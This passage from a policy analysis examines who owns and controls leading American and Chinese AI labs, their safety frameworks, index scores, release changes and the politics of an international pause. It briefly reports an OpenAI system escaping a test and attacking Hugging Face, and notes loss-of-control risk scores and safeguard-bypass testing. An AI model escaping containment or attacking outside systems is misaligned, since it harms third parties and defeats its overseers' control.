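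Tencent probably has little reason to prefer one start-up over another, such as Moonshot over Zhipu. But founders control DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and each founder's fortune depends on one company. Tencent would not need voting rights to ask all five start-ups for the same safety report before it next invested, but it is unclear whether they would agree. DeepSeek's investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no votes, which suggests that they needed DeepSeek more than it needed them.

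The Chinese state is in principle the shared investor best placed to make labs more cautious, because public bodies have money in most of the five and a government also has to deal with accidents that hurt the public. But the holdings belong to many separate offices. A city finance bureau that invested through a fund usually leaves the voting to the fund's manager, and cities compete to have successful AI companies. The central government influences labs mostly through its legal powers, not its shares.

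### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia in two rival labs

OpenAI and Anthropic also share many investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese group SoftBank. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Nvidia had committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026).

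The final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange gives exact figures for some of these stakes. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, before a small dilution by extra shares, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Seven companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public one: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Amazon also still holds loans to Anthropic that it can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

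| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Roughly 6%, from $50 billion announced in February 2026 |
| Google | 13.4% | Not in the February 2026 round |
| Microsoft | Probably under 1% | About 27% before the 2026 rounds |
| Nvidia | $10 billion bought at the listing | $30 billion announced in February 2026 |

The figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI is an estimate. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before it raised the $110 billion, so Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6 percent if Amazon invested all of it at that price. Later investors will have diluted this stake. By the formula, Amazon gains about 40 percent less when Anthropic beats OpenAI than it would if it owned only its Anthropic shares. That is close to the 43 percent at which the investor in the worked example began to oppose cuts to safety. Microsoft is in effect an owner of OpenAI alone.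 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Google as an investor in both labs, but OpenAI's February announcement does not mention Google.

Venture funds used to avoid backing direct competitors. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital were expected to join Anthropic's funding round. Sequoia has been an investor in OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter has called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. Of the 31 investors that Anthropic named in one 2026 round, at least 13 already owned part of OpenAI, according to a Doocs summary of *WIRED*'s reporting.

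Fund managers invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic because they do not know which lab will win. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026), said that large investors were "protecting their ability to create returns".

A shared investor might still help two labs trust each other, because it could see inside both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their abilities from each other. But labs have tried, for commercial reasons, to withhold information from investors who also back their rivals. According to PoweredbyAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*, Sam Altman acknowledged telling OpenAI's investors that anyone who made a "non-passive" investment in a rival would stop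 receiving OpenAI's confidential information. An investor who passed one lab's plans to another, or who arranged for both to slow down, could also break competition law.

The largest shared investors also supply the labs, which probably matters more than the overlap. Five of the seven companies in Anthropic's private sale already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Nvidia may not care much whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but it earns more if both keep buying chips. A pause might suit a purely financial investor but could cost a supplier a lot of revenue.

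Suppliers have some influence through contracts even when their shares carry no votes. In April 2026, according to Nolan, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Google can tie that money to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), and such targets reward early release. The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, and these sales made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its filing, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Zinner rightly points out that having such contractual rights does not prove that any supplier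 has used them to apply pressure.

### Who has the votes

Anthropic's founders and a trust have voting control of the company. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing to register its shares for sale, describes five classes of stock. Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Public shareholders split the other 49.9 percent.

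The founders' control does not depend on their wealth. Together they own about a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share that gives them control votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders cannot agree. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

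The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven members of the company's board. The general vote fills the other three seats, so neither the founders nor any investor can fill a majority. Because the trustees have no stake, neither V nor *a* affects what they gain, and they are free to accept a loss that a shareholder would resist.

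It is uncertain how much they would use that freedom. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. An agreement that bound its rivals might therefore affect Anthropic's pace more than any change in its shareholders would.

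At OpenAI, too, the largest investor does not control the board. After the 2025 conversion, Microsoft held 27 percent of the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which it grew, held 26 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in the lab. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). Although the foundation's mission may favour caution, its wealth depends on one lab.

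An investor without a vote can still be powerful. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to go. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article on how AI start-ups are structured, trace the conflict to OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company, which OpenAI had justified by safety concerns. The theory of common ownership would not have predicted that Microsoft would side with the board, because its stake in AI labs was almost entirely in OpenAI at the time.

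In both countries, investors with stakes in several labs mostly lack votes, and the people who do vote mostly have a stake in only one lab. Anthropic's trustees are the main exception. WireScreen's account of the Chinese start-ups describes no similar trustees, which is one lasting structural difference between the American and Chinese labs.

### Restrictions on cross-border investment

Sequoia Capital might have been a cross-border investor in AI labs if it had not split from HongShan, its Chinese arm, in 2023. Sequoia has since backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, while HongShan owns shares in four of the five Chinese start-ups. The partners of a single firm would have had an interest in most of the leading start-ups in both countries, and less to gain from a race between them.

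Governments on both sides have since made such a position nearly impossible. An American rule has restricted investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI since 2 January 2025. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule bans the deals that most directly threaten national security and requires investors to report others to the Treasury after they close. Because the Treasury does not review deals in advance, investors must judge whether a deal is legal and face penalties for breaking the rule, so many will probably avoid doubtful cases.

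After Meta tried to buy Manus, China also began to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, had led a $75 million investment in Manus in the spring of 2025, when the company was worth about $500 million. Critics in America objected to funding a Chinese competitor. Manus moved to Singapore shortly afterwards. Chinese companies had long made such moves to appear less Chinese, a practice that lawyers call "Singapore washing".

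On 27 April 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks ordered the purchase undone. This was the first foreign acquisition the office had publicly stopped since its rules took effect in 2021. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the office looked beyond the company's legal address and considered where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China and where the engineering team had developed.

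The planning agency that houses the office also told several private companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American money unless the government approved, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*. The Bloomberg report relies on unnamed sources, and no published rule sets out the policy.

A change in stock-market listing rules affects other foreign investors too. Chinese start-ups have usually raised foreign money through a holding company abroad. The Information reports that the securities regulator has signalled it is now less likely to approve listings by such companies. In the first quarter of 2026 it cleared only one company with an offshore structure to list in Hong Kong, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April, and Moonshot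 has discussed doing so with its lawyers. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* notes that the process takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise foreign capital. Of the five start-ups, only MiniMax keeps a holding company abroad.

The investment restrictions probably did little direct harm to safety. An American fund with 2 percent of Moonshot and no vote could not have made it delay a model, and there is little reason to think that American shareholders ever made a Chinese lab more careful. The restrictions mostly removed the possibility of such influence, along with some information, since large private investors can question managers and see accounts that the public cannot. In each country, a few rich and well-connected people also lost a financial reason to prefer calm relations.

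The restrictions also have a security purpose, since American officials worry that investors bring expertise and contacts along with their money, and that this helps China's armed forces. A government that believes this will not accept the risk just to make labs slightly less eager to race.

### What a stock-exchange listing reveals

Listing on a stock exchange could restore some of that information, since a listed company must publish facts it once told only its investors. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic completed its share sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Wheatley, 2026), and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun are all reportedly preparing to list. Within a few years, most of the independent labs in both countries may be publishing regular accounts.

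The documents already contain facts that matter to an agreement. MiniMax's listing made the register of its offshore parent public, so a foreign government can see who controls the company. Anthropic's filing shows who elects its directors, how much computing capacity it has promised to buy, and how much it depends on companies that compete with it. Anthropic also warns in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that misleads investors in such a document can face lawsuits and fines, so the statements are more reliable than those in a press release.

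Listing also creates new common owners. Index funds, which buy shares in every large company, already own shares in Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba, and will add Anthropic and perhaps some of the Chinese start-ups. The American investment rule, as the Treasury first issued it, exempted publicly traded shares that carry no special rights, so Americans could buy shares in some Chinese AI companies on an exchange but not privately. Index funds are more like the airlines' shareholders than the drug start-ups' investors, because they own small stakes and rarely tell managers what to do. At Anthropic and MiniMax, the founders could outvote them anyway.

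Disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, so they require only limited information about safety. A company must report what could affect the value of its shares. A failed safety test might meet that standard if it delays an important product, but a dangerous ability that the lab discovers and quietly fixes might not. Accounts can show how much a lab spends on computing, but not what it trained or which tests it skipped. In China, listing can also move a company further from foreign investors, because the regulator presses companies to dissolve their offshore structures first, which brings more of each company under Chinese law.

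Disclosure is also uneven. Google, Alibaba and Tencent have been public companies for years, but their accounts cover much more than their labs, so investors learn less about Qwen than about MiniMax. DeepSeek, which has the most concentrated ownership of the five Chinese start-ups and few known foreign ties, will have to publish a prospectus only if its reported listing in Shanghai goes ahead.

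## Do labs with different origins behave differently on safety?

Neither shareholders nor stock-exchange rules make labs test their models for dangerous abilities, so safety depends heavily on each lab's voluntary commitments and practices. If origins shape conduct, labs in the same country that were founded in different ways should differ on safety. Origin seems to matter somewhat among American labs and very little among Chinese ones, but the samples are tiny.

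### Promises on paper

The five leading American labs or their parent companies and China's Zhipu signed the Seoul pledges, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance did not. Signatories agreed to set limits on risk and to publish by February 2025 a safety framework explaining how they would judge and limit severe risks.

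In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to China's industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 companies signed in early February 2026 the alliance's commitments on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

The table compares the two general texts with the frameworks that five American labs had published by June 2026. The last column follows the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's founders include Max Tegmark, the physicist who raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute in Beijing.

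| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | American frameworks, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own limits for severe risks | None | Five labs have them, rarely with numbers |
| Testing before release | Required; also before and during training "as appropriate" | Safety tests, including red-teaming | Extensive at three labs, thinner at Meta, large gaps at xAI |
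| Outside audit | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Disclosure of safety practices, but no audit | Anthropic has outsiders review its procedures; Google DeepMind has no audit |
| A crossed threshold | No release or further development if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | No provision | Several labs may relax their rules if competitors do not take similar precautions |

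The two general texts differ most on what a lab must do after a bad test result. The Seoul signatories promised to stop, but the Chinese text sets no limit. A Chinese signatory could run every test, find that its model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, and release the model without breaking a promise. The Seoul text requires little more than the Chinese one on outside audits, since a company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

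Signing a commitment has not guaranteed that a lab keeps it. By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Zhipu had not published a framework, and neither had the French company Mistral, another signatory. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they had never promised to. The Chinese commitments also had little effect. In late 2025, a year after Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 of the three companies' open-source coding models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk. Testers posing as non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards.

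The American frameworks are longer and more specific, but they leave gaps. Much of the testing they describe protects the public but not the lab, whose staff may use a model for weeks before anyone outside sees it. Only OpenAI discloses how its outside tests relate to internal use, and it indicates that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. None of the nine companies in the index had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

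### The AI Safety Index and the Risk Monitor

For the index, the Future of Life Institute's staff gathered public documents about the nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, then judged the evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+).

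The index relies mainly on what companies publish, which the institute cannot verify, so it cannot reliably distinguish a careless lab from a secretive one. Only five companies answered the survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The index also rewards agreement with the institute. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey, and another whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index also omits Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Tencent and ByteDance.

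A foreign government could not safely use the index to judge how likely a lab is to cause an incident. OpenAI came second, but a month after the index's evidence cutoff its system escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. This does not show that OpenAI was more careless than Meta, because a lab with more capable models has more opportunities for such an accident and may be more willing to report one.

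Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor assesses models from 15 developers, rather than the companies themselves, on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, Concordia combines a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities with its scores on tests of safeguards. A capable model that readily helps an attacker gets the highest risk index.

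*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes the platform's early results, reported that the highest index for each danger rose over a year, by between 17 percent for chemical weapons and 50 percent for loss of control. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had low and stable indices, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply. In August 2026, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold.

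The monitor's main advantage is that a company cannot improve its result by publishing a better policy document. But the index can rise just because a lab's models have become more capable while their safeguards stayed the same. The index also doesn't account for the fact that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards, so it probably understates the danger from most Chinese models. Concordia works closely with Chinese labs and officials, which gives it access but may also give it a reason to soften its criticism.

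### Three Chinese labs change their practices

The index stopped collecting evidence just before Chinese labs began to change how they release models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and made its weights open immediately. Two months later it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use its most sensitive abilities. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

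Zhipu released the weights on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That condition would not cover a criminal group, which would not ask for a licence anyway. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* instead describes the licence as the standard MIT one, which would require no review. It also contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

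Zhipu seems to have been only partly prepared. The company wrote on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability had developed faster than it expected late in training. But Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, though a lab that trains a model in a dangerous skill should expect the model to acquire it. The delay was also good publicity. Alongside the model, Zhipu launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which advertised the ability the company was restricting.

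Moonshot changed its practice more fundamentally. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the official British and American testing bodies. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. This does not prove Kimi K3 was less well protected than its American competitors, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their abilities.

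In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and practice environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, against 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

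Filtering suits an open-weight model because users can remove trained refusals more easily than they can supply knowledge the model never acquired. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed the previous Kimi on the test. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability. This standard depends on what other labs have already released, so the level of danger it permits will rise whenever a competitor publishes a more capable model.

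In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed lab created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, which will work on keeping models within human instructions and on limiting their use for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes it as the first such department at a Chinese frontier lab. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), the department took over an existing responsible-AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models, and planned to recruit ten researchers worldwide. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a separate company-wide department that deals mainly with training data.

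The department's head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed and came to ByteDance from Google. OpenAI also gave the name "Preparedness" to its team for severe risks. This is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if safety practices spread when people move between labs. The journalist 郑 notes in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that ByteDance has not said whether the department can demand further tests or delay a release.

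### Comparing labs within each country

The table compares how each lab was formed with its framework, score and most notable recent change. A dash means the index does not cover the lab or no comparable change stands out.

| Lab | Formation path | Framework by June 2026 | Index score | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breakaway from OpenAI | Yes | 2.66 | Weakened its pledge to pause |
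| OpenAI | Nonprofit start-up | Yes | 2.28 | Weakened its pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Start-up bought by a platform company | Yes | 2.01 | Weakened its pledge to pause |
| Meta | Platform company's lab | Yes | 1.32 | Weakened its pledge to pause, but tested more |
| xAI | Start-up backed by its founder | Yes | 0.65 | Stopped answering the index's survey |
| Zhipu | University spin-out | No | 0.88 | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights |
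| Alibaba | Platform company's lab | No | 0.87 | – |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund's lab | No | 0.47 | – |
| Moonshot | Start-up by a returnee | – | – | Removed cyber data from training |
| ByteDance | Platform company's lab | – | – | Created a safety department |

The American labs' scores fit their founding stories fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders presented them as a response to the dangers of AI, came first and second. DeepMind, whose founders made Google promise an ethics board, came third. Meta's lab, which began as an open research group without a safety mission, came fourth.

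xAI is an exception. Musk had warned for years before founding it that AI could be catastrophic, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its framework contains thresholds but no procedure for how crossing one affects release decisions. A founder's fears therefore do not guarantee a careful lab, even when the founder has the control to act on them, as Musk does.

The scoring method also creates part of the pattern. One indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic and OpenAI earn credit for how their founders set them up, whatever they do later. The Risk Monitor avoids this problem because it tests only models, and it also found Claude and GPT safer than Grok. Origin may therefore have had some real effect in America, but five labs are too few to separate the effect of a founding mission from that of the money and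 talent the same labs attracted.

Origin makes almost no difference to the Chinese labs' scores. Zhipu, a university spin-out that signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba, a platform company that did not, scored 0.01 points apart. DeepSeek scored lower, but it also disclosed less and did not answer the survey. The 2026 changes came from a university spin-out, a returnee's start-up and a platform company within about ten weeks of one another, which suggests a common cause outside the labs.

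Platform companies also differ from one another, even though they are in the best position to be careful. Google scored 2.01, Meta 1.32 and Alibaba 0.87. Of the other three American labs, Anthropic ranked first among the American five, OpenAI second and xAI last.

The five American labs average 1.78 overall and the three Chinese labs 0.74, a gap only about half as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI. The difference comes mainly from certain domains. On risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, the American labs average 1.78 and all three Chinese labs got an F. On current harms, which covers models' safety benchmark results and the damage they have done, the American average is about 1.5 and the Chinese about 1.4. Zhipu and Alibaba did better in this domain than Meta and xAI.

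The American labs' larger advantage is thus in the tests and policies they disclose. This is partly an advantage in safety, since a lab that doesn't test for a dangerous ability won't find it. But American courts and newspapers also uncover more about American companies, for example through lawsuits over users' deaths, so the Chinese labs' respectable scores on current harms may partly reflect a lack of reporting.

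### Capability, chips, law and customers

A lab's distance from the frontier may explain its safety behaviour better than its origin does. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as capable in cyber tasks as a four-month-old Anthropic model. A lab that follows the leaders has less reason to hold back an ability that other companies already sell, and it can learn from their mistakes.

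Zhipu's and Moonshot's behaviour fits this explanation well. Zhipu had the same founders, shareholders and laws in June 2026 as in August, but it released GLM-5.2 immediately and delayed GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on exploitation tests. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and had filtered its successor by October. A model's new abilities can explain a change within the same company over a few months, but the company's origin cannot. The explanation also fits DeepSeek's and Mistral's low scores, since DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models when the institute chose its companies.

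A shortage of compute is another possible reason. Lawfare's contributors report that nearly every AI researcher they met in China complained of it. Thorough safety tests require many runs of a model, often with different tools, and use chips that labs also need for training and for serving paying customers. The shortage also encourages labs to publish weights. An expert interviewed by Scientific American argues that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence if others run its model.

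Access to chips cannot fully explain the labs' scores. A safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy requires almost no compute, yet the three Chinese labs in the index had published neither. xAI has some of the largest data centres in the world but scored below Zhipu and Alibaba.

Legal duties differ between the countries too. Chinese law requires companies to have their public-facing services assessed before launch, but the assessment has mostly covered forbidden content. Companies deal with the regulator in private, so they get little credit in an index based on public documents. The institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. The reviewers still concluded that the Chinese labs' scores largely reflected those rules rather than the labs' own initiative.

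State pressure may also have prompted the changes of 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as banning public release. Two of the three have since changed how they handle safety. In October, a week before Moonshot announced its limits, the government proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot must have begun filtering its data before then, because filtering has to happen before training, but it could have anticipated the policy.

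The fourth explanation is customer demand. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 382 million active users in June 2026, according to 郑, and the company wants them and its business clients to let agents handle files and carry out tasks. A client may accept a chatbot that sometimes writes a poor paragraph, but not an agent that deletes a folder or obeys an instruction hidden in an email. 杨 (2026) reports in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that ByteDance's lab now believes safety determines whether models can be used on a large scale. This motive comes as much from selling agents as from being a platform company, and Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, has it too.

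### Compliance in China and retreat in America

There is good evidence that Chinese labs treated safety as compliance in the recent past, as Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said. Before ByteDance's reorganisation, Chinese labs' safety teams mostly worked inside their companies' general compliance departments, according to 杨. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology noted that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to extreme risks. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity".

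Chinese labs' reliance on state guidance is risky because the guidance asks for little on extreme risks. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped to shape Chinese AI rules, said that the rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. The state is therefore counting on the judgement of labs that are waiting for it to tell them what to do about the worst dangers.

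There is real evidence of change, but it is uneven. In February 2026 the academy added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. The limits at Zhipu and Moonshot concern hacking, which the Chinese government is also trying to control. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety on loss of control stagnated. ByteDance's department, with its broader remit, is the best sign so far that a Chinese lab is looking beyond what regulators currently demand. If the department has the power to stop a release and uses it over a danger that no rule mentions, compliance with regulation will no longer explain the lab's behavior.

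American labs also act on safety partly because the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute notes that five of them published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one. But the labs have retreated from the demanding part of those frameworks, the promise to stop. Anthropic once committed to pausing alone if it could not make a model safe enough, and now says it will consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to its competitors' actions. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitment and that Meta had weakened its own.

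The different origins of these four labs may have influenced which of them wrote the most detailed promises, but they did not prevent any of the labs from dropping promises that had become burdensome. Similarly, all four restricted or banned military work at some point, then reversed course and sought defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

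Competition is the obvious reason labs' safety promises take account of rivals, and the labs say so. Such a promise is not necessarily dishonest, since a lab that stops alone does not end the danger. But reviewers warned that if every lab excuses itself whenever another does less, all of them can become as careless as the least careful lab. Moonshot's policy of staying behind what others have released similarly depends on what rivals do, although Moonshot has a very different origin and government.

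In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they could support slowing or pausing frontier model development. They would do so only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify. None of them has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

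## Can each government make its labs keep an international promise?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind say they would support a pause only if rival labs abroad stopped too. Only governments could arrange that, and each would then be responsible for companies it does not run. Each government would need the power to punish its labs and enough agreement at home to keep using that power for as long as the promise lasts.

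### Whose consent does a deal need?

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in a 1988 article on diplomacy and domestic politics, which compared a negotiation between governments to a game played at two tables. The negotiators bargain with each other at one table, while each also bargains at a second table with the people at home whose agreement the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries, companies and voters. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the range of deals that enough of those people would accept. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

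Suppose the United States and China negotiate how many days before release a lab must hand its model to official testers. The American president could get anything from 10 to 30 days accepted at home, and the Chinese leadership anything from 20 to 60, so they could agree on any figure from 20 to 30. If a new Congress then refuses to go above 22 days, the only possible deals are at 20 to 22 days, which suits the American labs. Putnam pointed out that a small win-set, or range of deals acceptable at home, can bring a negotiator better terms, because he can honestly say that his legislature would reject anything more. If Congress's limit drops to 15 days, no deal is possible, even though neither leader has changed his mind.

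Putnam also distinguished two ways a government can break a promise. It may cheat because it benefits from cheating, or it may mean to keep its word but find that people at home will not carry out the promise, which he called involuntary defection. The other side often cannot tell which has happened.

The United States runs this risk whenever it signs a treaty, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve. President Carter signed a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but asked the Senate to set it aside a few months later, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed, and the chemical industry's main trade association had lobbied for it. Support from the regulated companies can widen the American win-set, so the three labs' conditional support for a pause is useful to a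 negotiator.

In China the national legislature ratifies treaties but does not overrule the Communist Party's leaders. Whether China keeps a treaty depends more on the ministries and local governments that have to enforce it. Under the 1987 ozone agreement, China had promised to stop making CFC-11, a refrigerant and foam-blowing gas, by 2010. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of an unexpected rise in global emissions of the gas. Factories had apparently been making and using it illegally. Emissions fell again after Beijing cracked down, so the central government could enforce its promise once it paid attention, but local officials had failed to enforce it for several years.

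The table applies Putnam's method to four possible promises about AI.

| Promise | Whose consent Washington needs | Whose consent Beijing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons | President, armed forces | Party leadership, armed forces |
| Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | President, the lab that had the incident | Party leadership, the lab, the ministry that runs the channel |
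| Test every frontier model before release | Labs, if testing is voluntary; Congress, for a lasting duty | Party leadership, regulators, ministries that promote AI |
| Pause development together | Congress, labs and probably the courts | Party leadership, ministries, cities with money in the labs |

### The paradox of state strength

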